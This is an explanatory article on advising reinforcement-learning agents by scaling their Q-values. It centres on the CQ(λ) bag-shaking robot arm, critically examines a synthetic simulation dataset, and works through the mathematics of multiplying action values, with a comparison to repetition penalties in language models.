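# Human advice as scaling of Q-values in reinforcement learning

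## What are Q-values, and where can a human change them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents keep a table of numbers called Q-values, each of which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a certain action in a certain situation. A person can advise the agent while it learns by scaling these values, without needing to see or understand the table. The person picks a plain command such as "slightly increase sideways shaking", and the system multiplies a group of Q-values by some number, which makes the agent more or less likely to choose those actions.

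The usual reason to involve a person is that trial and error is slow and can be dangerous on a physical machine. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, survey the many ways a person can advise a learner. They count a teaching signal as advice if the teacher can give it without carrying out the task, which separates advice from demonstration.

### States, actions and rewards

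In *A human-robot collaborative reinforcement learning algorithm*, Kartoun, Stern and Edan (2010) worked with a real robot arm that had to shake the contents out of a plastic bag. A toy version of this task with invented numbers is enough to introduce the terms.

The agent's actions are swings of the bag by the arm along one of three axes: up and down, sideways, or forwards and back. The state is the information about the present situation that the agent uses to choose an action. In the toy version, it is just the axis of the last swing. Strictly, a state should include everything about the past that affects what happens next, so a proper version would also record how full the bag is. After each swing, the agent receives a numerical reward, which here is the number of objects that fell out. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

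The agent tries to maximise the total reward over the future, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an object that drops out on the third swing from now counts 0.81 times as much as one that drops out on the next swing. With γ = 0, only the next swing matters.

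The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of this discounted total if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Another name for it is the action value. Three states and three actions make nine Q-values, and the stored list of them is the Q-table:

| Last swing (state) | Up and down | Sideways | Forwards and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up and down | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
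| Sideways | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Forwards and back | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value in the current state. In every row of this table, the greedy action is the sideways swing.

### How the agent corrects its table

At the start the entries can be arbitrary, all zeros for instance. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects one entry after every action:

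Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward that followed and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The bracketed term is the gap between the target and the old Q-value, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap the agent closes in one update.

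Suppose the last swing was up and down, and the arm now swings sideways. The entry for this state-action pair is 3.0. Two objects fall out, so r = 2. The new state is "sideways", where the highest Q-value is 5.0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 6.5, which is 3.5 above the old entry. With α = 0.1, the agent closes a tenth of that gap, so the entry rises from 3.0 to 3.35. The other eight entries do not change.

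Most of that target came from another entry in the table, the 5.0, and only the 2 came from the environment. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes it as learning "a guess from a guess" and illustrates it with a drive home. A driver leaves the office expecting a trip of 30 minutes, and after 25 minutes is stuck on the motorway with perhaps 25 more to go. The driver can correct the first estimate towards 50 minutes without waiting to arrive. Even though it learns from its own estimates, Q-learning converges to the true optimal values in the tabular case, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

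One-step updates carry news slowly. If a sequence of ten actions leads to a reward and all the Q-values start at zero, the first pass corrects only the last action in the sequence, the second pass can reach the one before it, and so on. Eligibility traces speed this up. The agent keeps a second number for each state-action pair, the trace e(s, a), which rises when the agent visits the pair and then shrinks by the factor γλ at every step, where λ is a further setting between 0 and 1. If δ stands for the bracket in the update above, the agent now corrects every pair at once, each in proportion to its trace:

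Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ e(s, a)

In the worked example, δ was 3.5 and the latest pair gained 0.35. With λ = 0.5, the factor γλ is 0.45, so a different pair visited one step earlier would gain about 0.16, and one visited two steps earlier would gain about 0.07. Setting λ = 0 restores the one-step update. Q-learning with traces is called Q(λ), and Kartoun, Stern and Edan based their algorithm on it.

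### How the agent chooses

An agent that always took the greedy action would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong. Exploration means trying other actions to learn about them. Sutton and Barto tested a purely greedy agent on 2,000 random problems, each a repeated choice among ten actions with noisy rewards. The agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never tried that action again.

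The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the greedy action, and with probability ε it picks at random among all the actions, the greedy one included. For a state with n actions this gives

P(greedy action) = 1 − ε + ε/n  and  P(each other action) = ε/n

With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the arm takes the greedy swing about 93% of the time and each of the others about 3%. These probabilities depend only on which action has the highest Q-value. In the first row of the table, the sideways swing would be chosen about 93% of the time whether its value were 3.0 or 300.

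Softmax choice also takes account of how far apart the values are:

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every action b in the state, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ, a positive number, sets how random the choice is. At τ = 1, the agent chooses an action about 14% as often as one whose value is two higher, as the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* shows. For the first row of the table (2.0, 3.0 and 1.0), the probabilities at τ = 1 are roughly 24%, 67% and 9%. At τ = 10 they are 33%, 37% and 30%, so the choice is nearly random. Adding the same amount to all three values doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the values.

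Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the same update, except that its target contains the Q-value of the action the agent actually chooses next instead of the highest Q-value available. In the worked example, if the arm's next swing were an exploratory up-and-down one with a Q-value of 1.0, Sarsa's target would be 2.9 instead of 6.5, and the entry would fall from 3.0 to 2.99.

Sarsa is therefore an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory moves. Q-learning is off-policy, since it learns about the greedy policy while the agent follows another. Sutton and Barto compare the two on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and stepping off a cliff gives −100, with ε = 0.1. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, along the edge, and its random moves sometimes took it off the cliff. Sarsa learned a longer,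 safer route and collected more reward during training.

Because Q-learning is off-policy, its one-step target is the same whether the agent, chance or a human advisor picked the action. Eligibility traces complicate this because they pass later rewards back to earlier actions, and those rewards may follow from an action the greedy policy would not have chosen. Watkins's Q(λ) avoids this problem by resetting all traces to zero after a non-greedy action.

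### Where a human can enter

The agent learns Q-values from reward, derives a policy from the Q-values, and uses the policy to choose an action. Najar and Chetouani classify methods of using advice by whether the advice enters at the reward, the Q-values, the policy, or the action.

A person can change the reward, which is called reward shaping. A supervisor who likes a swing presses a button, and the agent adds a point to its reward for the objects that fell out. The new reward is R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the human's part. Because the agent treats the extra point like any other reward, it also credits earlier actions, which the supervisor may not have meant to praise. Sutton and Barto advise against using the reward to teach an agent how to do its task. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. They suggest that the initial policy or initial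 value function, or influences on these, are better places for such knowledge.

A human can also change the stored Q-values, which the survey calls value shaping. For the arm, the supervisor's system might raise every entry in the sideways column. Published versions have included rules of the form "if this condition holds, then Q(s, a) is at least 1". In another version, by Kuhlmann and colleagues, a separate advice unit added a constant to an action's value whenever a rule recommended the action and subtracted a constant when a rule advised against it.

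Further along, advice can act on the policy and leave the table alone. In a method by Knox and Stone the agent first learns a model, Ĥ(s, a), of how much approval a human gives to each action in each state. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

where the weight β sets how much the approval counts. Suppose the last swing was up and down, β is 1, and the model predicts an approval of 2 for another up-and-down swing and 0 for the rest. The up-and-down swing now scores 4.0 against 3.0 for sideways, and the arm takes it, although the table still ranks sideways higher. Knox and Stone call this action biasing, and the survey files it under policy shaping.

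Finally, a person can intervene in the action itself. A supervisor might say "only sideways or forwards and back for now", and the agent chooses from those two. The survey's term for this is decision biasing. The advice doesn't directly change the agent's internal numbers, so the agent learns from it only by following it and experiencing the results. Rosenstein and colleagues used a variant for continuous actions, such as motor commands, in which the robot carried out a weighted mixture of its own choice and the supervisor's.

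Scaling can belong to either of the two middle types. It is a stored change if the system writes the multiplied Q-values back into the Q-table, and a form of action biasing if the system multiplies the Q-values only while the agent is choosing an action.

### What an advisor knows

Advice can also concern either past actions, which Najar and Chetouani call feedback, or future ones, which they call guidance. The most common kind of feedback is evaluative: a "good" or "wrong", or a number between −1 and 1, for what the agent has just done. It does not identify the best action, so the agent must still find that by trial and error. Guidance narrows the search in advance. People seem to want to give both. In experiments by Thomaz and colleagues, teachers who could give only evaluative feedback also used it to hint at what the agent should do next. The learning algorithm processed those hints as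 evaluations of past actions, and learning suffered. Performance improved significantly once Thomaz and Breazeal gave teachers a separate channel for guidance.

"Slightly increase sideways shaking" is guidance, and it is unusually broad because it names a kind of movement but no particular state. The survey calls such broad advice general, and calls advice about the current situation contextual. Designers have mostly collected general advice as written rules before learning starts, though according to the survey there is no reason it could not be given at any time.

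According to Najar and Chetouani, a teacher who writes rules needs to understand the task, how the environment behaves, and the robot's sensors and effectors. Writing a rule that sets Q-values is even harder. Someone watching the arm may see clearly that sideways swings empty the bag faster but still be unable to say whether the entry for one sideways swing after another should be 5.0 or 8.0.

A human adviser can't see everything that determines the correct Q-value. If sideways swings kept dropping one object every two swings forever, the discounted total would be about 5 with γ = 0.9, but only about 1 with γ = 0.5. The bag eventually empties, so the true value is lower and depends on how much is left in it and how well the agent will act later. The other Q-values in the same row are half-learned estimates that change from swing to swing, so even a correct value could be out of proportion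 to them and mislead the agent's next choice.

Maclin and colleagues first wrote their advice about Q-values with absolute numbers, as in "Q(s, a) is at least 1", but later devised a form that reads "prefer action a to action b". A preference needs no number, but it has to name the two actions and the condition under which it holds. An advisor who knows only that moving sideways looks promising, and perhaps roughly how promising, does not know enough to state such a preference.

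## How did a supervisor guide a bag-shaking robot without seeing its Q-table?

Uri Kartoun, Helman Stern and Yael Edan developed CQ(λ), a collaborative version of Q(λ), at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. A robot running CQ(λ) tracks its success and asks a person for help when its recent results are poor. The person answers with a few plain commands, and the system multiplies Q-values in response to each one. The work was part of Kartoun's doctorate, which Stern and Edan supervised, and led to his 2008 thesis, *Human-Robot Collaborative Learning Methods*.

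The robot arm was meant to inspect suspicious bags. According to Hayadan, a science news site that described the research while it was under way, the arm was to grab a bag that might contain anthrax or the Ebola virus and empty it onto a test surface. Standing next to such a bag would be dangerous, so the advisor used a computer some distance away, which could connect to the robot over the internet or by satellite.

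In *Human-robot collaborative learning system for inspection*, Kartoun, Stern and Edan (2006) tested the algorithm on a Motoman UP-6, a fixed-base industrial robot arm. The arm had to empty a suspicious bag, working alone or with an operator's commands depending on how well it was learning.

DBbun's *CQ(λ) Bag-Shaking Dataset* consists of synthetic training records generated in January 2026 by a later simulation of the task. It includes a full list of the simulation's settings and shows in detail how a system of this kind can work, but the physical arm may have used different settings.

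### Positions, moves and rewards

The simulated arm can move along three axes, X, Y and Z, and has 19 states. One is the centre position, and the other 18 are points at three distances in each direction along each axis. For example, S(Y+2) is the point at the second distance in the positive Y direction.

From the centre, the arm can move to any of the 18 outer points at either of two speeds, so it has 18 × 2 = 36 actions there. DBbun gives the number as 72, which doesn't match the options it lists. From an outer point, the arm can return to the centre or make a mirror move to the matching point on the opposite side. If these are the only two moves and each is possible at both speeds, the outer points have 18 × 2 × 2 = 72 state-action pairs, which may be where DBbun's figure came from. The whole Q-table would then have 36 + 72 = 108 entries.

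An episode is one attempt to empty the bag, and the simulated bag holds five objects. The reward for a step is

r = 20 × n / t

where n is the number of objects that fall during the step and t is the time in seconds since the episode began. An object that falls after 2 seconds earns 10 points, and one that falls after 20 seconds earns 1 point. If the five objects fall after 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds, the episode earns 20 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.7 = 27.7 points. The first object alone accounts for nearly three quarters of this.

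The agent also discounts future rewards in the usual way, with a discount factor γ of 0.95 per step, which gives it a second incentive to finish quickly. A reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its size, and the larger t reduces it further.

The 19 states do not include how much time has passed or how many objects remain in the bag. They also leave out two variables in the simulator that affect what falls out, the tightness of the knot and the entanglement of the bag. The agent therefore has a single Q-value for a given swing from a given point, which can only be an average over situations ranging from a full, tightly knotted bag to a loose, almost empty one.

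A person watching the bag might notice some of what the states leave out, such as a knot coming loose, which is one reason to expect human advice to help. But the advisor can pass this on only if the controls allow it.

### When the robot asks for help

After each episode, the simulated robot records a success if the total reward was above 25 points. It then works out the share of successes among its recent episodes:

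L = (successes in the last N episodes) / N

and compares L with a threshold Λ. If L is below Λ, the next episode is semi-autonomous, meaning that the robot asks for advice. Otherwise the robot continues on its own. In the simulation N is 15 and Λ is 0.65. Ten successes in the last 15 episodes give L = 0.67, and the robot works alone. Nine give L = 0.60, and it asks. The program blocks requests during the first five episodes and allows at most 150 in a run of 500.

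In *A human-robot collaborative reinforcement learning algorithm*, Kartoun, Stern and Edan call this ability to switch modes "self awareness". In practice it is a self-test of learning performance, which in the simulation uses the moving average and threshold just described.

A window of 15 episodes is short enough for luck to matter. If episodes succeed or fail independently, a robot whose policy succeeds 79% of the time would still fall below the threshold and ask for help in about 7% of windows. A robot that succeeds 58% of the time would ask in about two thirds of windows, and in the rest, luck would keep it from falling below the threshold.

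The average also reacts slowly. If the last 15 episodes were all failures and the advisor then gives perfect advice, the robot needs ten successes in a row before L rises above 0.65. Until then, the robot keeps asking for help it no longer needs. A shorter window would react faster but produce more false alarms.

The test measures how well the robot performs, not whether it is still improving. A robot that is learning quickly from a bad start asks for help, while one that has been stuck at a 75% success rate for a hundred episodes mostly does not, even if a person could see how to do better.

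According to Hayadan, the robot depends less on the person as it learns, until it works with full autonomy, and the amount of human intervention measures how autonomous it has become. That measure is only useful for comparing robots with the same threshold. If the designer lowered Λ from 0.65 to 0.50, the simulated robot would ask for help only after seven or fewer successes in 15, so it would look more autonomous without having learned anything more.

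The definition of success affects the robot's requests for help in a similar way. Under the simulation's reward formula, an episode in which one object falls after 0.75 seconds and the other four never fall earns 26.7 points and counts as a success. An episode in which all five fall together after 5 seconds earns 20 points and counts as a failure, though it is clearly better for an inspector who needs to see everything in the bag. The robot would ask for help after many episodes of the second kind but not after many of the first.

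### Six controls with five options

When the robot asks, the advisor sets six controls. Three of them concern moves from the centre, one each for X, Y and Z, and the other three concern swings that begin at the outer points of each axis. Every control has the same five options. "Keep current" leaves the Q-values as they are, and in the simulation the other four options multiply them by these numbers:

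| Strength | Increase | Decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Significantly | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Suppose the advisor chooses "significantly increase" for moves from the centre along Y. That axis has six outer points, and the arm can move to each at two speeds, so the action group for this control has 12 Q-values. The system doubles all of them. Q-values of 3.0 for a long, fast move and 1.0 for a short, slow one would become 6.0 and 2.0. The effect on the arm's behaviour depends on the other Q-values in the row and on how the agent chooses actions.

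The advisor can give commands without knowing that the Q-values exist. Each command refers to a kind of movement that a person can see, and the program lists the table entries that belong to that movement. The advisor also does not have to find a correct absolute value, because the command only raises or lowers the agent's own estimates.

The interface requires little from the supervisor, but it also limits the advice they can give. Six controls with five options each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but the supervisor can't use any of them to express a preference for longer or faster swings. The system multiplies all 12 entries by the same number, so the ratios between them stay the same, and the agent still has to learn the best distance and speed from its rewards.

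In the simulation, DBbun assigns each axis an effectiveness of 1.00 for Y, 0.50 for X and 0.35 for Z. The three distances have values of 0.40, 0.70 and 1.00, and the two speeds 0.80 and 1.00. If the program multiplies the three factors, as their names suggest, a long, fast move along Y scores 1.00. A random move from the centre scores 0.39 on average, and a random move along Y scores 0.63. Knowing the best axis would therefore take the robot about two fifths of the way from random moves to the best one, leaving the rest to the agent.

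Some moves along Y, the best axis, are poor. A short, slow move along Y scores 1.00 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, slightly below the 0.35 for a long, fast move along Z, the worst axis. The command to increase Y is generally good advice, but it also doubles the values of some poor moves. Finer controls for distance and speed would avoid this, but the advisor would have more to set and would need to know more about the task.

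The advisor also can't make the settings depend on a condition. If they see that the knot has come loose, they can't tell the robot to change its movement whenever that happens. They can only choose different settings the next time the robot asks, and the system will apply those settings whether the knot is loose or tight.

The simulation records one set of commands per advised episode, so the person does not have to steer individual swings. This suits a remote connection, because a delay of a few seconds would make joystick control of the arm difficult but hardly matters when the commands apply to a whole kind of movement.

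### How the advice combines with learning

The robot keeps learning during an advised episode. It chooses swings using the scaled Q-values, objects may fall out of the bag, and the robot updates its Q-table from the rewards as Q(λ) normally would. *A human-robot collaborative reinforcement learning algorithm* describes this as the robot combining the advisor's knowledge into its learning function.

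The simulation uses λ = 0.75 and γ = 0.95, so γλ is about 0.71, and a state-action pair visited two steps earlier receives about half the correction of the latest pair. When an object drops, the agent gives credit to the last few swings, which makes sense because a bag may need several shakes before anything comes loose. If an advisor's command led the arm into a series of Y swings that works, the whole series receives credit.

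DBbun also raised the step size α from its normal 0.02 to 0.07 in advised episodes. An agent that updates only one table entry toward a fixed target needs 35 updates to close half the gap with α = 0.02, but 10 with α = 0.07. An advised episode therefore changes the table much more than an ordinary one, even without the multipliers.

### Results with the physical arm

In Kartoun and colleagues' 2006 experiments, the average reward was 21.25% higher with CQ(λ) than with standard Q(λ). The 2010 journal paper, *A human-robot collaborative reinforcement learning algorithm*, reports that CQ(λ) converged on a shaking policy faster than Q(λ) in the plastic-bag task.

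Faster convergence can raise the average reward even if the final policy is no better. In an invented example, a poor policy earns 10 points per episode and a good one earns 20. A robot that learns alone needs 40 episodes to find the good policy, so it averages 16 points over 100 episodes. With advice it needs only 6 episodes and averages 19.4 points, a gain of 21.25%, although both robots end up with the same policy. A gain of this size is therefore not evidence that the advised robot ended up with a better way to shake the bag.

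These results are the most relevant to the original idea because they come from a real arm and a real bag. In both comparisons, though, the alternative was a robot without human help. CQ(λ) adds a person's knowledge, a rule for when to ask for it, and a method for putting it into the Q-table, and the comparison with Q(λ) measures only their combined effect. The robot might have gained just as much if the person had used the same knowledge differently, for instance by forbidding the arm to move along one axis.

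Hayadan reported that Kartoun also applied the algorithm to a mobile robot that was learning to navigate. The site also suggested uses in space. In December 2006, astronauts tried to free solar panels on the space station by shaking them, and a robot arm might practise such a job on the ground with human help before doing it in orbit. A rover on a distant planet could use the same approach, working alone when it had no contact with Earth and taking advice when it did. Like the bag task, these proposals depend on the person being able to help from far away and only some of the time.

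The experiments began without a mathematical proof. A science forum user who signed as Uri Kartoun asked how to prove that the new algorithm converged or that it was better than others, and linked to a video of a first bag experiment from January 2006. In another post, Kartoun tried to prove that a collaborative agent, which learns from other agents as well as from its environment, is superior. Kartoun added several conditions to make the proof possible, but two steps were still missing.

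A proof of this kind needs some condition on the quality of the help, since a person who always recommends the worst axis will slow the robot down. The standard convergence result for Q-learning does not provide such a proof, because it concerns where the Q-values end up after unlimited practice, and the claimed advantage of CQ(λ) is that the robot gets there sooner.

### Results in the simulation

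The synthetic dataset covers ten runs of 500 episodes with Q(λ) and ten with CQ(λ), which makes 10,000 episodes in all. DBbun reports these approximate results:

| Measure | Q(λ) | CQ(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward per run | 7,100 ± 380 | 9,200 ± 350 |
| Mean reward per episode | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Success rate | 58% | 79% |
| Mean length of an episode | 31.5 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Requests for help, all runs together | 0 | 1,200 |

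The total reward was about 30% higher with CQ(λ), a difference of 2,100 points. If the ± figures give the spread between runs, this difference is more than five times that spread, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The robot asked for help in about 120 of the 500 episodes in each run. Most requests came between the 5th and the 250th episode, and they became less frequent as performance improved, which agrees with Hayadan's description of a robot that gradually stops needing help. The extra reward averaged about 17.5 points per request, slightly more than the 14.2 points that the unaided robot earned in an average episode. This is a small gain for a person who has to set six controls each time, though it might be worthwhile if every bag were dangerous.

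The reported success rates are too high for the mean rewards. An episode counts as a success only if it earns more than 25 points, and rewards are never negative. A mean of 14.2 points therefore limits the success rate to 14.2 / 25 = 57%, and a mean of 18.4 limits it to 74%. The reported rates are 58% and 79%, so they can't be averages over the same 500 episodes as the mean rewards. They may describe only the later part of each run, when the robot had learned more.

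The time figures are also hard to reconcile. The dataset has about 500,000 recorded steps, or 50 per episode. If each step lasted 0.25 seconds, as the time setting suggests, an average episode would take 12.5 seconds, less than half of either reported mean. The reward figures are consistent with each other, since 500 episodes at 14.2 and 18.4 points give 7,100 and 9,200. They are therefore the safer basis for a comparison.

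### How much of the simulated gain comes from scaling?

The most obvious problem with crediting the 30% gain to scaling is that the step size was also higher in advised episodes. With about 120 advised episodes in a run, the sum of the step sizes over all episodes is around 60% higher for CQ(λ) than for Q(λ), and most of the increase comes early, when the agent has the most to learn. A larger step size also makes the estimates noisier, so it does not always help. DBbun's comparison cannot isolate the effect of the step size because it does not include a Q(λ) agent given the same increase in the same number of early episodes, without any scaling.

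Exploration may account for another part of the difference. Both agents use epsilon-greedy choice, with ε falling from 0.50 at the start to zero by the 120th episode. After that, an unaided agent tries a new swing only if its updates change which action has the highest Q-value. The advised agent can also switch actions when scaling changes which Q-value is highest. Some of the benefit of advice might therefore disappear if the unaided agent explored for longer.

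There is also the question of what the simulated advisor knows. It is a fixed list of settings, and the list matches the order of effectiveness that the same program gives to the axes:

| Axis | Effectiveness | Moves from the centre | Swings from outer points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1.00 | Significantly increase | Significantly increase |
| X | 0.50 | Slightly decrease | Keep current |
| Z | 0.35 | Significantly decrease | Significantly decrease |

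DBbun states that this strategy is aligned with the environment. The simulated advisor knows the best axis before the first swing, and its advice never changes. A human advisor has to judge from watching the bag, and might reasonably expect vertical shaking to work best. The simulation therefore shows what correct advice can do, but not how often a person would give it.

The fixed list also makes the simulation a weak test of asking for help at the right moment. All of the roughly 1,200 requests received the same answer, so requests after the first gave the robot no new information. A designer could have built this knowledge into the agent before training, for example by giving the Y moves higher initial values.

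DBbun lists the superiority of CQ(λ) among its data-quality checks. For example, CQ(λ) should cross the success threshold earlier, and its lead in total reward should grow over time. The dataset is useful for studying how CQ(λ) works, but it can't independently confirm the results from the physical arm because it must show these patterns to pass its own checks.

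## What happens to the agent's choices when a group of Q-values is scaled?

Each control on the advisor's interface has an action group g, and each option has a multiplier m. When the advisor picks an option, the system changes every Q-value in the group:

Q(s, a) ← m × Q(s, a)  for every pair (s, a) in g

Suppose the arm is at the centre and, to keep the arithmetic short, has only one move along each axis, with Q-values of 4 for X, 3 for Y and 5 for Z. The table below applies the simulated advisor's settings for moves from the centre in DBbun's dataset. Its results are derivations from these invented Q-values, not measurements:

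| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value before | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Multiplier | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Q-value after | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Softmax probability before (τ = 1) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| Softmax probability after (τ = 1) | 4.7% | 93.6% | 1.7% |
| Epsilon-greedy probability before (ε = 0.1) | 3.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy probability after (ε = 0.1) | 3.3% | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The greedy action changes from Z to Y, and both softmax and epsilon-greedy agents now strongly favour Y. If the advisor instead increases Y's Q-value only slightly, to 3.75, and leaves the other two alone, Z's is still higher. A softmax agent then chooses Y about 17% of the time instead of 9%, but an epsilon-greedy agent behaves exactly as before. The simulated robot uses epsilon-greedy choice, so advice has no immediate effect on it unless the greedy action changes.

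### When the greedy action changes

Let a be the greedy action and b another action in the same state, and suppose both have positive Q-values. After scaling, b ranks above a if m_b Q(s, b) > m_a Q(s, a), or

m_b / m_a > Q(s, a) / Q(s, b)

For one action to overtake another, the ratio of their multipliers must exceed the inverse ratio of their Q-values. Y overtakes Z if the multiplier ratio is above 5/3 (about 1.67), and the simulated advisor's settings give 2.00/0.40 = 5. To become the greedy action, Y must also pass X, which needs a ratio above 4/3.

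No pair of options gives a ratio above 5, so a single round of advice can't make an action greedy if its Q-value is less than a fifth of the highest one.

A sensible-looking command can move the arm from one wrong axis to another. If an advisor who wants Y slightly decreases Z and changes nothing else, Z falls to 3.75 and X, at 4, becomes the greedy action. Slightly increasing Y at the same time doesn't help, because Y rises to 3.75 and X is still the greedy action.

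Software for language models uses much the same operation. These models write by giving a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then choosing among the tokens. To reduce repetition, many programs divide the positive scores of tokens that have already appeared by a number θ greater than 1. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, derived the condition under which this changes the greedy token. If the top token has a positive score z and the runner-up, which has not appeared before, is a gap d below it, the choice changes when

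d < z (1 − 1/θ)

This is the condition above with m_a = 1/θ and m_b = 1. For Z and X, the gap is 1 and the right-hand side is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so the choice changes. Hollows checked the formula on StarCoder2-7B, a model that writes code, at 48,919 positions in its output. The formula predicted almost perfectly where the penalty would change the choice, and in all 27,720 cases where the choice changed, the new choice was the previous runner-up.

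### Scaling every action in a state

If the advisor gives all three axes the same command, the order of the Q-values stays the same and so does the greedy action. An epsilon-greedy agent's choices don't change at all. A softmax agent's choices do, because

e^(mQ/τ) = e^(Q/(τ/m))

Multiplying every value in a state by m has the same effect as dividing the temperature by m. Doubling all three values raises the probability of Z from 67% to 87%, and multiplying them by 0.40 lowers it to 47%. An advisor who scales up all the values because the robot seems to be doing well therefore makes it explore less.

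This also matters for the three controls that affect swings from the outer points. If the control for Y swings covered both the mirror moves and the returns to the centre, it would multiply the Q-values of all actions at the outer Y points by the same factor, and the greedy action there would never change. The group has to include the mirror moves but not the returns to keep the arm swinging along Y.

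Even when a group covers only some of a state's actions, scaling affects how a softmax agent chooses within the group. For example, if two Y moves have Q-values of 3 and 1, at τ = 1 the agent chooses the first about 7 times as often as the second. Doubling the values to 6 and 2 raises that ratio to about 55. The advisor meant to recommend an axis, but the command also makes the agent less likely to try different distances and speeds along it.

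### Repeating and reversing a command

If the system stores each change, repeated commands multiply together. The table shows what happens if the advisor slightly increases Y several times and no learning takes place in between:

| Commands | Q-value of Y | Greedy action | Softmax probability of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | Z | 9% |
| 1 | 3.75 | Z | 17% |
| 2 | 4.69 | Z | 35% |
| 3 | 5.86 | Y | 63% |

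With an epsilon-greedy agent, the first two commands would seem to do nothing, and the third would suddenly change the arm's main movement. An advisor watching the arm might well conclude that the first two had failed and switch to a stronger command too soon.

Three slight changes in the same direction have about the same effect as one significant change. Three slight increases multiply a Q-value by 1.95, and one significant increase multiplies it by 2.00. For decreases, the factors are 0.42 and 0.40.

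However, increases and decreases don't cancel. A significant increase followed by a significant decrease multiplies a value by 2.00 × 0.40 = 0.80, so if an advisor raises Y and then changes their mind, Y ends up at 2.4 instead of 3. After ten such reversals, Y would be about a tenth of its original value. The slight options have the same flaw, but the loss is smaller, since 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.94. A designer could avoid this by using reciprocal pairs, such as 2 with 0.5 and 1.25 with 0.8.

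Ten significant increases in a row would take Y from 3 to 3,072. Later rewards normally bring the value back down, at a rate that depends on the step size and how often the agent tries the action.

### Values of zero

If the Q-table starts with zeros everywhere, scaling changes nothing before the first reward, because any multiple of zero is zero. Advice given during this period is lost, although this is when the agent knows least and could use it most. The simulation's five initial episodes without advice give some entries time to rise above zero.

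The problem continues after the first reward. Suppose an object falls on the arm's first move along Z, and the Q-values at the centre are now 0 for X, 0 for Y and 5 for Z. No combination of commands can make Y the greedy action. Doubling Y leaves it at 0, and decreasing Z only brings it closer to 0, so Z remains the greedy action even after a hundred decreases. With a softmax agent, the probability of choosing Z would at least fall from 99% to 79% after one significant decrease.

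Zeros also change the effect of a group command. Suppose two of the 12 Q-values for moves from the centre along Y are positive and the other ten are still zero. A significant increase doubles the two and leaves the ten at zero. The advisor recommended the whole axis, but the agent becomes more likely to repeat the two moves it has already found and no more likely to try the others.

### Negative and shifted values

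Doubling a Q-value of −5 gives −10, so scaling up a negative value lowers it. Negative Q-values are common in tasks where the agent loses points at every step. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested human advice on a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the agent lost 1 point at every time step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The bag task avoids this problem because its rewards, and therefore its true Q-values, are never negative.

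The reversal can be large. Subtracting 8 from each value in the three-axis example gives −4 for X, −5 for Y and −3 for Z. Softmax depends only on the differences between values, so the agent's choices before the advice don't change, and the probability of Y is still 9%. The simulated advisor's commands then change the values to −3, −10 and −1.2. With the original values, these commands raised the probability of Y to 94%, but now they lower it to about 0.01% and raise the probability of Z to 86%.

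Hollows describes the same problem in software for language models. An early version of the repetition penalty divided the scores of all repeated tokens, which made tokens with negative scores more likely. In 2019, a user reported the error to Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library, and the accepted fix was to divide positive scores and multiply negative ones. A Q-table could use the reverse rule, multiplying positive values and dividing negative ones, so that a significant increase would turn −5 into −2.5.

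That determines the direction of the change but not its size. If every value in the original example is 10 higher, the agent has 14 for X, 13 for Y and 15 for Z, and the initial softmax probabilities are the same. A slight increase now raises Y to 16.25, which makes it the greedy action with a probability of 72%. With the original values, the same command raised Y's probability only to 17%, and Z remained the greedy action.

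A seemingly harmless change to the rewards can cause a shift like this. If a designer adds one point to the reward for every step in a task that never ends, and γ is 0.9, every true Q-value rises by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best policy stays the same, but every multiplier now has a larger effect relative to the gaps between the values.

Hollows measured the effect of a shift on five language models. Each model wrote 200 continuations twice, once with 5 added to all its scores and once with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the two versions were identical. With the corrected penalty at θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed. These percentages overstate how often the shift changed a choice directly, because after the first difference the model was choosing each token based on different preceding text. But the first difference usually came early, at a median position between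 4 and 10 on four of the five models. When the penalty subtracted a fixed amount from the scores instead, none of the 40,000 tokens per model differed.

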